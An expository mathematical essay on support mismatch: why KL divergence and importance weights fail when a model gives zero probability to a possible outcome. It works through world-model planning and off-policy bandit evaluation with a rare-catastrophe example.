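# Support mismatch: why KL divergence and importance weights become infinite when a model rules out a possible outcome

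## What a likelihood ratio needs: absolute continuity and the main distances between distributions

Support mismatch is a failure that can occur whenever someone uses samples from one probability distribution to draw conclusions about another. For example, an engineer might have a million runs of a simulator and want to estimate the same controller's expected performance on real roads. A company might have a log of what its old recommendation system showed people and want to know how a new system would have performed. The standard technique in both cases is to weight each sample by its likelihood ratio, which is its probability (or density) under the distribution of interest divided by its probability (or density) under the distribution that produced it. Statisticians call this ratio an importance weight when they use it this way.

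Reweighting works only if the distribution that produced the samples gives some probability to every outcome that can happen under the distribution of interest. If it rules an outcome out, that outcome never appears in the samples, and no weight can make up for its absence. When this condition fails, several popular measures of the distance between distributions, including the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, become infinite, and so do many of the guarantees that researchers have built on them.

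Below, P is the distribution of interest, and Q is either the distribution that produced the samples or a model that stands in for P.

### When Q covers P

Suppose a world P produces a catastrophe with probability 0.0001 and an ordinary day with probability 0.9999 each day. A model Q of this world gives the catastrophe probability 0 and the ordinary day probability 1. We assume the exact zero here; how a learned model comes to contain one is a separate question.

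The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes to which it gives positive probability or, for a continuous distribution, positive density. In the two-outcome world, P's support contains both outcomes and Q's contains only one. P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, written P ≪ Q, if every event that has probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. This condition fails here because the catastrophe has probability zero under Q and 0.0001 under P. The reverse condition, Q ≪ P, holds. A model that gives probability to outcomes that never happen is wasteful, but the likelihood ratio is still defined at those outcomes and equals 0.

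For a finite list of outcomes, P ≪ Q means that P's support lies inside Q's. In a continuous distribution, each single point usually has probability zero, so the definition uses events instead. Verdú (2024), in *Relative information spectra with applications to statistical inference*, gives an example. Distribution A puts half its probability on the point 2 and spreads the other half evenly from 0 to 2. Distribution B puts a third on the point 1, a third on the point 2, and spreads the last third evenly from 1 to 4. A quarter of A's probability lies between 0 and 1, where B has none. Conversely, 5/9 of B's probability lies where A has none, and most of that is at exactly 1, where A has density nearby but probability zero at the point itself. So neither distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the other, even though their ranges overlap.

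Support mismatch cannot occur between any two normal distributions on the real line with positive variance. Their densities are never zero, so each distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the other.

### The step at which the identity needs P ≪ Q

If P ≪ Q, the Radon–Nikodym theorem guarantees that there is a function dP/dQ, the Radon–Nikodym derivative, which converts probabilities under Q into probabilities under P. The name is more forbidding than the object. For discrete outcomes dP/dQ is P(x)/Q(x), and for continuous ones it is the ratio of the two densities, so in both cases it is the likelihood ratio. Write w(x) for it. Then for any function f with a finite average under P, say a loss,

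E_P[f] = E_Q[w f].

On the left is the average loss in the world P. On the right is the average of weight times loss over samples from Q, which is the thing one can compute. For discrete outcomes the derivation is short, and the condition enters at only one point. Start from the definition of the average under P, and split the sum according to whether Q gives the outcome any probability:

E_P[f] = (sum of P(x) f(x) where Q(x) > 0) + (sum of P(x) f(x) where Q(x) = 0).

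In the sum over outcomes with Q(x) > 0, we can multiply and divide each term by Q(x). Each term becomes Q(x) · w(x) · f(x), and the sum becomes E_Q[w f]. This step assumes nothing about P and Q. We can't rewrite the sum over outcomes with Q(x) = 0 in the same way, because we would be dividing by zero. To reach the identity we have to drop that sum, and P ≪ Q lets us do so because it makes every P(x) in the sum equal to zero.

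Without the licence, the correct statement is

E_Q[w f] = E_P[f] − (sum of P(x) f(x) where Q(x) = 0).

Verdú proves more generally that, for any two distributions, discrete or not, the weighted average under Q equals the average under P over only those outcomes where the ratio is finite. The calculation leaves out the other outcomes without a division-by-zero error, because a sample from Q never lands where Q(x) = 0.

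If the catastrophe has a loss of 1,000,000 and the ordinary day has a loss of 0, the true expected loss is 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100, but the model's expected loss is 0. Reweighting does not help. Every sample from Q is an ordinary day with weight 0.9999 and loss 0, so the weighted average is 0 for any number of samples.

The identity can still hold for a particular f without absolute continuity. The missing sum contains the product P(x) f(x), so it is zero if f is zero wherever Q is. If f is a loss, for example, Q can leave out an outcome with zero loss and the expected loss will still be correct. The identity holds for every f only if P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q.

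### Unsupported mass

The Lebesgue decomposition theorem puts the missing part in general form. Relative to any Q, it splits any P into a part that Q covers and a part that Q does not:

P = λ P₁ + (1 − λ) P₀,

where P₁ ≪ Q, and P₀ sits entirely on an event that has probability zero under Q. The number 1 − λ is the unsupported mass: the total probability that P places where Q has none. It is 0 exactly when P ≪ Q. It is 1 when the two distributions have nothing in common.

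In Verdú's construction, P₁ is P conditional on the outcome falling in Q's support, and P₀ is P conditional on it falling outside. Verdú calls λ the "coefficient of absolute discontinuity" and defines it as the smallest probability that P gives to any event that has probability 1 under Q. Despite the name, λ equals 1 when P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q.

In the two-outcome world, λ is 0.9999, P₀ assigns probability 1 to catastrophe, and P₁ assigns probability 1 to an ordinary day. Q also assigns probability 1 to an ordinary day, so it equals P₁, and any test confined to the part of P that Q covers will show a perfect fit.

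Putting f = 1 into the corrected formula shows that the average weight under Q is 1 minus the unsupported mass. The weights average to 1 with full coverage and to 0.9999 in the two-outcome world, so in principle one could detect a mismatch by checking whether the average falls short of 1. I doubt this would help much in practice. If the weights have a standard deviation of 1, which is modest, it takes about a hundred million samples to bring the standard error of their average down to 0.0001, the size of the shortfall. The check also requires exact, normalised values of P(x).

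### Five distances

Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced their divergence in 1951. It is the average under P of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

KL(P‖Q) = sum of P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Outcomes with P(x) = 0 contribute nothing by convention, because p ln p tends to 0 as p does. An outcome with P(x) > 0 and Q(x) = 0 makes KL(P‖Q) infinite. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (Ye, 2026) therefore restricts KL(P‖Q) to cases where the support of P lies inside the support of Q.

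KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Osaki (2026), in *A Note on the Kullback–Leibler Divergence in Discretized Empirical Distributions*, compares two distributions over ten categories that have the same support and the same ten probabilities in a different arrangement. The divergence is 0.603 nats in one direction and 0.403 in the other, so both values are finite. Osaki also points out that when one support lies strictly inside the other, one direction can be finite while the other is infinite. In the two-outcome world, for example, KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/0.9999), or about 0.0001, while KL(P‖Q) is infinite. Readers of a KL term therefore need to know which distribution is on the left. In Ye's example, the training of generative models, the data distribution is on the left and the model is on the right, so the model must give positive probability to every training example to keep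 the divergence finite. Any probability the model assigns to things absent from the data never makes the divergence infinite.

The chi-squared divergence is the variance of the likelihood ratio under Q, or

χ²(P‖Q) = (sum of P(x)²/Q(x)) − 1.

The χ² divergence is also infinite when P ≪ Q fails. Verdú has to state this as a separate clause of the definition because the variance of the weights does not show it. In the two-outcome world, every sample from Q has weight 0.9999, so the measured variance is exactly 0 and the divergence appears to be zero, even though its sum contains the term 0.0001²/0.

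Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event, which equals half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)|. It is symmetric and never exceeds 1. Here it is 0.0001. Squared Hellinger distance is

H²(P, Q) = 1 − (sum of √(P(x) Q(x))),

also symmetric and also at most 1 on this scale (some textbooks double it). Here it is 1 − √0.9999, about 0.00005.

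All four distances are f-divergences. Each averages a convex function f of the likelihood ratio t under Q, then adds a term for the part of P that Q does not cover. In Verdú's general formula, this term is the unsupported mass times the slope that f approaches for very large t. For total variation, f is ½|t − 1| and the slope is ½. For squared Hellinger, f can be ½(1 − √t)², whose slope also tends to ½. An unsupported mass of 0.0001 therefore adds 0.00005 to each. For KL(P‖Q), f is t ln t, and for chi-squared it is (t − 1)². Both slopes grow without limit, so any positive unsupported mass makes these two divergences infinite, whether it is 10⁻³⁰ or one half.

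The Wasserstein distance differs in that it depends on how far apart the outcomes are. Ye describes its simplest form, the "earth mover's distance", which multiplies each amount of probability moved by the distance it travels and takes the smallest total that turns P into Q. If the ordinary day is at 0 on the loss scale and the catastrophe is at 1,000,000, turning P into Q means moving 0.0001 of probability a distance of 1,000,000. The Wasserstein distance is therefore 100, which is also the error in the expected loss. The definition involves no division, so disjoint supports don't make the distance infinite. On an unbounded space it can still be infinite if one distribution has very heavy tails.

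*On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (2002) shows how these quantities bound one another. It compares Wasserstein distance with total variation using couplings, which are ways of drawing one sample from P and one from Q jointly. Under the coupling that makes the two samples differ least often, they differ with probability equal to the total variation distance, and when they differ they are at most the diameter of the space apart. So the Wasserstein distance is at most the diameter times the total variation. In the two-outcome world this bound is 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100, which is exactly the Wasserstein distance. On a bounded space, distributions that approach each other in total variation, Hellinger, KL or chi-squared therefore also approach each other in Wasserstein distance. The reverse is not true. For example, a distribution concentrated at 0 and one concentrated at 0.001 are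 0.001 apart in Wasserstein distance, but their total variation is 1 and their KL divergence is infinite in both directions.

### What Pinsker's inequality gives

Theorems in machine learning often control a KL divergence, while what people care about is a difference in expected loss. Total variation connects the two. If a loss lies between 0 and M, its averages under P and Q differ by at most M times the total variation. Pinsker's inequality then bounds total variation by KL:

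TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q)/2), with KL in nats.

Total variation is symmetric, so the inequality also holds with KL(Q‖P) on the right. In the two-outcome world, KL(P‖Q) is infinite and gives no useful bound. KL(Q‖P) is about 0.0001, so total variation is at most about 0.0071 and the error in expected loss is at most about 7,100. The true error is 100, so this bound is loose by a factor of 71.

Pinsker's inequality is uninformative when the KL divergence is above 2 nats, because its upper bound on total variation then exceeds 1, the largest value total variation can take. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), is better for large divergences because its bound stays below 1 for any finite KL.

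No function of total variation alone can bound KL from above, because in the two-outcome world total variation is 0.0001 and KL(P‖Q) is infinite. But if there are finitely many outcomes and Q gives each of them probability at least m > 0, then KL(P‖Q) ≤ ln(1 + 2 TV²/m). This bound goes to infinity as m falls to zero.

### Almost zero

Suppose the model gives the catastrophe a tiny probability q instead of zero. Then P ≪ Q, the identity is exact, and every quantity above is finite. Total variation, squared Hellinger and KL(Q‖P) hardly change once q is far below 0.0001. The other quantities behave as follows.

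| q | Weight on the catastrophe | KL(P‖Q) in nats | χ²(P‖Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 0.00036 | 0.0098 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁴ | 0.00082 | 1.0 |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁸ | 0.0017 | 10⁴ |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 10¹² | 0.0027 | 10⁸ |
| 0 | never drawn | infinite | infinite |

The KL column rises surprisingly little as q approaches zero, so it gives almost no indication that a zero is near. At q = 10⁻¹², the model understates the risk of catastrophe by a factor of a hundred million, yet the divergence is less than two thousandths of a nat. The catastrophe contributes 0.0001 × ln(0.0001/q), so each further tenfold reduction in q adds only 0.0001 × ln 10, or about 0.00023. For KL(P‖Q) to reach one nat, q would have to fall to roughly 10⁻⁴³⁴⁷. Even at the smallest positive number that standard double-precision arithmetic can represent, about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, the divergence is only 0.073 nats, but at exactly zero it is infinite.

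Osaki warns that categories with very small probability under the comparison distribution can strongly affect KL, which is true when P gives those categories substantial probability. But if P gives a rare catastrophe probability 0.0001, KL multiplies the logarithm of its importance weight by 0.0001, so that term can be small even when the weight is large. A small KL is therefore poor evidence that the weights are small.

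Chi-squared is far more sensitive because it grows in proportion to 1/q. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it also gives a stronger guarantee, that P assigns any event A a probability of at most √((1 + χ²) · Q(A)). With χ² = 10⁴ and Q(A) = 10⁻¹², this bound is 0.0001, almost exactly the true probability of the catastrophe.

When q = 10⁻¹², a million samples from Q will contain no catastrophe with probability 0.999999, and the reweighted estimate will be 0. With probability of about one in a million, a single catastrophe appears and the estimate is 10⁸ × 1,000,000 divided by a million, or 100,000,000. The average over the two cases is 100, as the identity requires, so the estimator is correct on average even though almost every run gives 0. Getting the standard error down to 10 would take about 10¹⁴ samples.

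Absolute continuity is necessary for a useful likelihood ratio but far from sufficient. A divergence can be infinite even when the two distributions have the same support. Let P and Q be normal distributions centred at 0, with variances 2 and 1. Each has the whole real line as its support, and KL(P‖Q) is only 0.15, but χ²(P‖Q) is infinite because the ratio of the densities grows too fast in the tails. If P is instead a Cauchy distribution, which has heavier tails, KL(P‖Q) is infinite too.

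### Vacuous bounds and silent errors

When P ≪ Q fails outright, what a person sees depends on the formula they are using.

Bounding the error in expected loss through Pinsker's inequality and KL(P‖Q) gives infinity here. The bound is true, since the error of 100 is less than infinity, but it is vacuous, meaning it tells us nothing useful about the error. A bound of 50,000,000 on a loss that cannot exceed 1,000,000 would also be vacuous. A vacuous bound is at least easy to recognise, so whoever gets one knows to look for another argument or other data.

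Someone who instead estimates the expected loss by reweighting samples from Q gets 0, which is finite and plausible but wrong by 100. The samples can't include the outcome that produces the loss. The usual checks don't reveal the error, because the weighted losses are all 0, so their sample variance is 0 and the standard confidence interval runs from 0 to 0. Drawing more samples from Q doesn't change the estimate.

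People often estimate divergences from samples, and the estimate can be finite even when the true divergence is infinite. An estimate of KL(P‖Q) from samples of Q averages w ln w, which here is 0.9999 × ln 0.9999, or about −0.0001. Samples from P are better because they can contain the catastrophe, but 10,000 of them will contain none about 37% of the time, and then the average log-ratio is again about −0.0001. KL divergence cannot be negative, so a careful analyst might suspect a problem, but most would round the estimate to zero and conclude that the model fits very well. They would find that the divergence is infinite only if the data from P included a catastrophe or someone already knew that P allows one.

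## A learned world model that leaves out a catastrophe

The two-outcome world above lasts one day, but a planning agent looks many steps ahead. It uses a world model, which gives the probability of each possible next state given the present state and the action. These probabilities can be learned from data or written by programmers. The effect of an omission that looks negligible in one step adds up over the course of a plan.

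Suppose the world has an ordinary state and a catastrophe. Whatever the agent does, each step from the ordinary state leads to the catastrophe with probability 0.0001 and otherwise back to the ordinary state. The catastrophe is absorbing, meaning the process never leaves it. Entering the catastrophe gives a reward of −1,000,000, and every other transition gives a reward of 0. The learned model matches the world except that it assigns probability 0 to entering the catastrophe.

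The probability of n ordinary steps in a row is 0.9999ⁿ, so the probability of the catastrophe is 9.5% within 1,000 steps, 63% within 10,000 steps, and 99% within 46,050 steps. Under the model, it is 0 for any number of steps. If a whole run of n steps counts as a single outcome, these percentages are the unsupported mass, which grows from 0.01% for one step to nearly 100% for a long run.

### Where exact zeros come from

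The simplest learned model is a table of frequencies. For each state, it lists the share of recorded steps that led to each next state, so an event missing from the record gets probability zero. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) says the main reason not to use the raw frequencies of a text corpus as a language model is that any new text would likewise have probability zero.

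As in the two-outcome world, 10,000 recorded steps miss the catastrophe about 37% of the time, and 30,000 steps miss it 5% of the time. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) uses the general formula for the number of samples needed to see a transition of probability ε at least once with probability 1 − δ. That number is at least ln δ / ln(1 − ε), which is 29,956 for ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.05. It grows roughly as 1/ε, and the engineer doesn't know ε. These figures also assume that catastrophes leave a record, but a wrecked vehicle may never upload its log, and someone cleaning the data may discard runs that ended abnormally.

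More data does not help when the model's design gives an outcome zero probability. A hand-written simulator gives zero probability to any event its programmers left out. If the code does not include burst tyres, none will occur in a million runs, and a model fitted to those runs will have no examples of them in its training data.

A deterministic dynamics model is a more extreme case, because it gives its single predicted next state probability 1 and every other state probability 0. If the real next state is the prediction plus a little continuous noise, it equals the prediction with probability 0, so the unsupported mass is 1 at every step, even if the model is accurate to the millimetre.

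Some families of distributions have bounded support, so fitting one can set the limits of what the model treats as possible. Suppose an engineer models wind gusts as uniform between 0 and some upper limit. The maximum likelihood estimate of that limit is the strongest gust on record. If the gusts are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, the next one after n observations exceeds the record with probability 1/(n + 1), which is 0.0001 after 9,999 gusts.

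Discretization also produces zeros, because dividing a continuous quantity into bins leaves some bins empty, and a frequency count gives those bins probability 0. Osaki adds a little probability to every category to keep the divergences finite, but this only works for categories that someone has defined. If a grid of states has no cell for "the bridge is gone", this method can't give that outcome any probability.

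A neural network that ends in a softmax exponentiates a score for each outcome on its list and divides each result by the total, so in exact arithmetic every listed outcome gets a probability above 0. In single precision, an outcome's probability rounds to exactly 0 if its score is more than about 104 below the highest one. An outcome that isn't on the list has no score, so its probability is 0 even in exact arithmetic.

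### Why validation rarely exposes the omission

Suppose an engineer records 10,000 steps of a process, restarting it after any catastrophe, then fits a frequency table on 8,000 of the steps and tests it on the other 2,000. The usual test is log loss, the average of −ln Q(x) over the events x that occurred, where Q(x) is the probability the model gave x. As Aboulalaâ points out, this score depends only on the probability of the observed event. An event that never occurs in the test set adds nothing to the loss, however badly the model misjudges its probability.

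The fitted table omits the catastrophe if none occurs in the 8,000 training steps, which has probability 45%. The table then gives every ordinary step probability 1, so each ordinary step in the test set has a loss of exactly 0. With probability 82%, all 2,000 test steps are ordinary and the table's total loss is 0. The true probabilities would have a loss of −ln 0.9999, or about 0.0001, per step on the same test, so an engineer who picks the model with the lower log loss would choose the table over the true probabilities.

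Validation exposes the omission only if the catastrophe is absent from the training steps but occurs in the test steps, which has a probability of about 8%. The log loss is then infinite, but the software may not report it as infinite. If a program caps the loss of any single prediction at 100, one catastrophe in 2,000 steps would add only 0.05 to the average loss, which is easy to mistake for noise.

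Switching to another score does not solve the problem, because the model's predictions are also 100% accurate on a test set with no catastrophes, and its simulated runs look just like the recorded ones.

### The simulation lemma

Even so, the simulation lemma bounds the damage to a plan of limited length. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the lemma in 2002 in work on exploration. It applies to a Markov decision process (MDP), a system in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the chosen action.

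Fix a policy, and let d be the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the world's distribution of the next state and the model's. In the example d is 0.0001. Start one run of the world and one run of the model in the same state. As long as they agree, draw their next states jointly, using the coupling that makes them differ least often. They then separate with probability at most d at each step. After t steps they are still together with probability at least (1 − d)^t, so the two distributions over states satisfy

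TV at step t ≤ 1 − (1 − d)^t ≤ t d.

Now suppose that each state pays a reward between 0 and 1, the same in the model as in the world. The expected rewards at step t differ by at most the total variation distance at step t. The value of a policy is its expected sum of rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t for a discount factor γ below 1. Adding up the differences with the simpler bound t d gives the simulation lemma:

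|value in the world − value in the model| ≤ γ d / (1 − γ)².

If the model also gets the rewards wrong by up to ε_R, the bound gains a further ε_R/(1 − γ).

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, keep the sharper expression 1 − (1 − d)^t. With correct rewards they get

|value in the world − value in the model| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − d)).

The older bound can become vacuous because t d keeps growing past 1, while two distributions can't differ by more than 1. For γ = 0.999 and d = 0.0001, the older bound is 99.9, the sharper one is 90.8, and the largest possible value is 1,000. For γ = 0.99999 and the same d, the older bound is about 1,000,000, which is ten times the largest possible value of 100,000, and the sharper one is about 90,900.

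The catastrophe causes a one-off loss of 1,000,000, so the expected loss over n steps is 1,000,000 times the probability of reaching the catastrophe by step n. The error in that probability is at most 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ, and a simpler but looser bound is n d. With d = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, the simpler bound gives an error in expected loss of at most 100,000, and the sharper one gives 95,167. The true expected loss is 95,167 and the model's is 0, so the sharper bound is exact and the simpler one is about 5% too high.

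The bound is exact here because this example has the same structure as the one Lobel and Parr use to prove that nobody can improve on their formula. They construct two models over two states. In the first, the process stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1. In the second, it moves with probability d per step into an absorbing state that gives a reward of 0. The second corresponds to a world with an absorbing catastrophe, and the first to a model that omits it. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, a 2026 paper on learned simulators, points out that progress now has to come from how people train the model, because a sharper analysis of the gap isn't available.

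The worst-case distance d can be replaced with an average. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma, with a constant twice as large, that averages the total variation over the states and actions the policy visits in the learned model. This average is enough even if the model never reaches the places where things go wrong. In the coupling, the two runs first separate from a state that both have reached, so the model has to be accurate there. Its errors in states that only the world can reach come after the separation, which the bound already includes.

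Planning with the model can also lead the agent to choose the wrong policy. Suppose a careful policy would prevent the catastrophe entirely at a cost of 10 per step. Over 1,000 steps it costs 10,000, while the careless policy has an expected cost of 95,167. Because the model leaves out the catastrophe, it assigns the careless policy a cost of 0. The planner therefore chooses the careless policy, and the expected cost is 85,167 higher than it would have been under the careful one. Lobel and Parr show that the shortfall from planning in the wrong model is at most the model's value error for the best policy plus its value error for the chosen one. Here the first error is 0 and the second is 95,167, so the bound is 95,167.

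The lemma turns a known error d in the model's probabilities into a bound on the loss, but the engineer can't learn d from the model alone. An engineer who suspects this particular catastrophe and has seen 10,000 steps without it can say with 95% confidence that its probability is at most about 0.0003 per step. The bound on the expected loss over 1,000 steps is then about 259,000, which is large but finite. An engineer who hasn't thought of the catastrophe will set d to 0 and get a bound of 0.

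### The same error through KL and through reweighting

Many analyses bound the error with KL divergence instead. The divergence between two distributions over whole runs is the sum of the expected divergences at each step. KL(P‖Q) is infinite at the first step, so it is infinite for runs of any length. Pinsker's inequality again gives a vacuous bound, while the sharper simulation bound equals the true error of 95,167.

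Reversing the arguments of the KL divergence gives a more useful bound. KL(Q‖P) is about 0.0001 per step and 0.1 for a run of 1,000 steps, so Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation by 0.224 and the error in expected loss by about 224,000. Replacing the exact zero with a tiny probability helps much less. If the model gives the catastrophe a probability of 10⁻¹² at each step, KL(P‖Q) over 1,000 steps is 1.66 nats and Pinsker's bound on the error is about 910,000, close to the maximum possible loss of 1,000,000.

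Reweighting the model's simulated runs, or rollouts, does not correct its estimate of the loss. The likelihood ratio of a rollout is the product of the ratios of its steps. Every rollout consists of 1,000 ordinary steps, each with ratio 0.9999, so every rollout has weight 0.905 and loss 0. The reweighted estimate is therefore 0 with no spread, and nothing in the sample reveals the error, as in the one-day example.

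Over 1,000 steps, the missing event lowers the average weight from 1 to 0.905, a shortfall large enough to notice. But computing the ratio 0.9999 requires the true probability of an ordinary step, and anyone who knows that probability already knows that something else sometimes happens. If the engineer estimates that probability from a record without a catastrophe, the estimate is 1, every weight is 1 and the shortfall disappears. It also disappears if the engineer divides the weights by their sum, a common way to stabilize such estimates.

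### Long-run averages

The simulation lemma's bound depends on the horizon and is uninformative when the horizon is unlimited. Suppose the loss is instead 1 for every step spent in the catastrophe and 0 for every other step. The true process eventually reaches the catastrophe with probability 1 and stays there, so its average loss per step over an infinite run is 1, while the average under the model is 0. The same holds if the true probability of catastrophe is 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻³⁰ per step, because a smaller probability delays the catastrophe but doesn't prevent it.

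*Continuity of the Value in Stochastic Games* (Solan, 2000) uses essentially this example, with a probability of 1/n of moving to the absorbing state. The transition probabilities converge as n grows, but the long-run value is 1 for every n and 0 in the limit. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wang and Atia, 2026) gives the same jump as a reason why worst-case planning is harder with long-run averages than with discounted sums.

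Discounting removes the jump. If the weights on the steps are scaled to sum to 1, the discounted average cost starting from the ordinary state is γp / (1 − γ + γp), where p is the probability of catastrophe per step.

| Probability of catastrophe per step | Average cost, γ = 0.999 | Average cost, γ = 0.99999 | Long-run average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.091 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0010 | 0.091 | 1 |
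| 10⁻⁸ | 0.00001 | 0.0010 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a fixed discount factor γ, the loss falls smoothly to 0 as p approaches 0. For a fixed positive p, it rises to 1 as γ approaches 1. Because these limits differ, calling the omitted probability "negligible" is meaningless without specifying a horizon. The sharper simulation bound, scaled in the same way, equals this formula exactly when d = p. It therefore also tends to 1 as the horizon grows, and for an unlimited horizon total variation gives no better guarantee than KL.

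Omitting the rare transition causes a jump when it turns a state that the process eventually leaves into one that it never leaves. This happens in the original example, where the model's ordinary state has no exit. There is no jump if the world and the model also share an absorbing safe shutdown state, which the process enters with probability 0.0001 per step. The real process then ends in the catastrophe with probability p/(p + 0.0001), so the error from omitting the catastrophe approaches zero as p does. The model is still badly wrong when p = 0.0001, because the catastrophe's probability is one half, but when p = 10⁻⁸ that probability is only about 0.0001.

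### When two models share their possible transitions

Several theorems guarantee continuity when the world and the model allow the same transitions. Solan proves one for stochastic games, in which two players with opposed interests jointly influence the transitions. These games are also called competitive Markov decision processes, and an ordinary MDP is the one-player case. The states, actions and payoffs are finite in number and stay fixed. If a sequence of transition functions converges to a limit, and each has the same support as the limit, then the long-run values converge to the long-run value of the limit. The example violates the support condition because every world with positive p allows a transition that the limit rules out.

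The proof shows why the support matters. For fixed strategies that depend only on the present state, the discounted payoff is a ratio of two polynomials in the transition probabilities, with non-negative coefficients when payoffs are positive. If every probability changes by a factor close to 1, both polynomials change by a factor close to 1, and so does the payoff. How close depends on the number of states but not on the discount factor γ, so the argument still holds as γ tends to 1. The argument fails if a probability changes from 0 to even 0.0001, because that factor is infinite.

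Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, turns this into a numerical bound. It covers a wide class of goals that depend on which states a run visits infinitely often, such as whether it ends in the catastrophe. If two models have the same supports, and no transition probability in one exceeds its counterpart in the other by more than a factor of 1 + r, then the probabilities of achieving the goal differ by at most

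(1 + r)^(2|S|) − 1,

where |S| is the number of states. In the version with a safe shutdown there are three states. A model that gets the catastrophe's probability right to within 1%, and changes nothing else materially, has a bound of 0.06 over an infinite horizon. The actual error is about 0.0025.

I don't expect to use this bound on a large model. With 100 states, it falls below 1 only if every probability is right to within about 0.35%. Estimating a probability of 0.0001 with a standard error of even 1% of its value takes about a hundred million steps. The theorem matters for its qualitative result that, when the supports match, the error goes to zero as the estimates improve. Chatterjee uses the same absorbing two-state chain to show that the error may not go to zero without this condition.

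Continuity of the value also does not settle whether a single strategy works in all nearby models. Chatterjee proves that one does for games in which the players take turns, which include MDPs. If a deterministic strategy is optimal in one model and depends only on the current state, it stays nearly optimal in every sufficiently close model with the same supports. For games with simultaneous moves, Neyman's *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) restates Solan's theorem for long-run payoffs and lists the corresponding question about strategies as open.

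Researchers who plan against a set of possible models need a similar condition. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that values vary continuously across the set if all its members have the same support and the set is closed. Wang and Atia use a weaker condition, a "uniform support gap", which requires some δ > 0 such that every transition probability in the set is either 0 or at least δ. A set that satisfies it may contain both a model with the catastrophe and a model without it. Their long-run values can still be 0 and 1, but a sequence of models with the catastrophe cannot converge to one without it, because the set excludes probabilities between 0 and δ.

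A common choice for the set is a KL ball, which contains every distribution p whose divergence KL(p‖Q) from the learned model Q is below some radius. If Q assigns probability 0 to the catastrophe, so does every p in the ball, however large its finite radius. Worst-case planning over the ball is therefore no more cautious about the catastrophe than planning with Q alone.

### What a known minimum probability adds

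Whether a model's support matches the world's has to be checked from data, and sampling alone may not be enough. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a coin in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*. Statistical model checking tests properties of a probabilistic system on sampled runs. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads has any chance at all, and 0 otherwise, but a finite run of tails can't settle whether heads is possible. They conclude that sampling gives no guarantee about reaching a state over an infinite horizon unless one knows either which transitions are possible or a positive lower bound p_min on the probability of every possible transition.

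In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021), Yang, Littman and Carbin study goals written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "never enter this state". They prove that a learner can come close to the best policy, with high probability and a number of samples fixed in advance, if and only if whether the goal is met can be determined within a fixed number of steps.

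If p_min is known, the long absence of an outcome is evidence that it is impossible. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015), in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, simulate a run until it appears stuck in some set of states. If the set has an exit, the probability that the run misses it in k visits to each state is at most (1 − p_min)^k. With p_min = 0.01, about 500 visits to each state give 99% confidence that there is no exit, but with p_min = 0.0001 the same confidence takes 46,050.

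The guarantee can fail if p_min is set too high. Suppose the engineer assumes 0.0001 but the catastrophe really has probability 10⁻⁶ per step. A run of 46,050 steps then contains no catastrophe with probability 95.5%. In that case the engineer certifies, with a stated confidence of 99%, that the ordinary state has no exit, even though the long-run average cost is still 1.

Daca and colleagues call p_min a light assumption in many realistic settings, which seems right for their examples. Chemists usually know bounds on reaction rates, and one can read the smallest probability off the code when a short program describes the system. But there are no known rates for a catastrophe that nobody has listed.

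## Evaluating a new policy from logs that never tried some actions

Unlike the samples in the previous section, which came from a model, a log of past decisions contains real rewards, but only for the actions that the old system took. To estimate how a new system would have performed, an engineer has to reweight those records. The support mismatch is now between the old and new policies instead of between the world and a model.

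The usual setting is the contextual bandit. Each round starts with a context x, such as a patient's vital signs or a customer's purchase history, which comes from a fixed distribution. A policy π chooses an action a with probability π(a|x), and the action earns a reward r whose average for that context and action is q(x, a). The action has no effect on later contexts, so each record needs only one likelihood ratio, whereas over many steps the ratios multiply and can become enormous. The value of a policy is its average reward:

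V(π) = E_x[sum over a of π(a|x) q(x, a)].

The logging policy π₀ produced the data, and the target policy π is the one to evaluate. Each record holds the context x, the action a, the reward and the propensity π₀(a|x), which is the probability that the logging policy chose a in context x. The logs don't show what the other actions would have earned.

### Inverse propensity scoring

The inverse propensity score (IPS) estimator goes back to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. It multiplies each logged reward by a likelihood ratio and averages over the n records:

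V̂_IPS = (1/n) × sum over i of [π(a_i|x_i) / π₀(a_i|x_i)] r_i.

Contexts and rewards follow the same distributions under both policies, so their probabilities cancel, leaving only the ratio of the action probabilities.

The IPS estimator needs absolute continuity, which in this field is called full support, common support, overlap or positivity. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) defines the logging policy as having full support for π if π₀(a|x) > 0 wherever π(a|x) > 0. This condition makes IPS unbiased, just as absolute continuity makes any reweighted average correct. The propensities cancel in the average of a weighted reward, which leaves the sum of π(a|x) q(x, a) over the actions that the logging policy can take. Under full support, π gives every other action probability 0, so this sum equals V(π).

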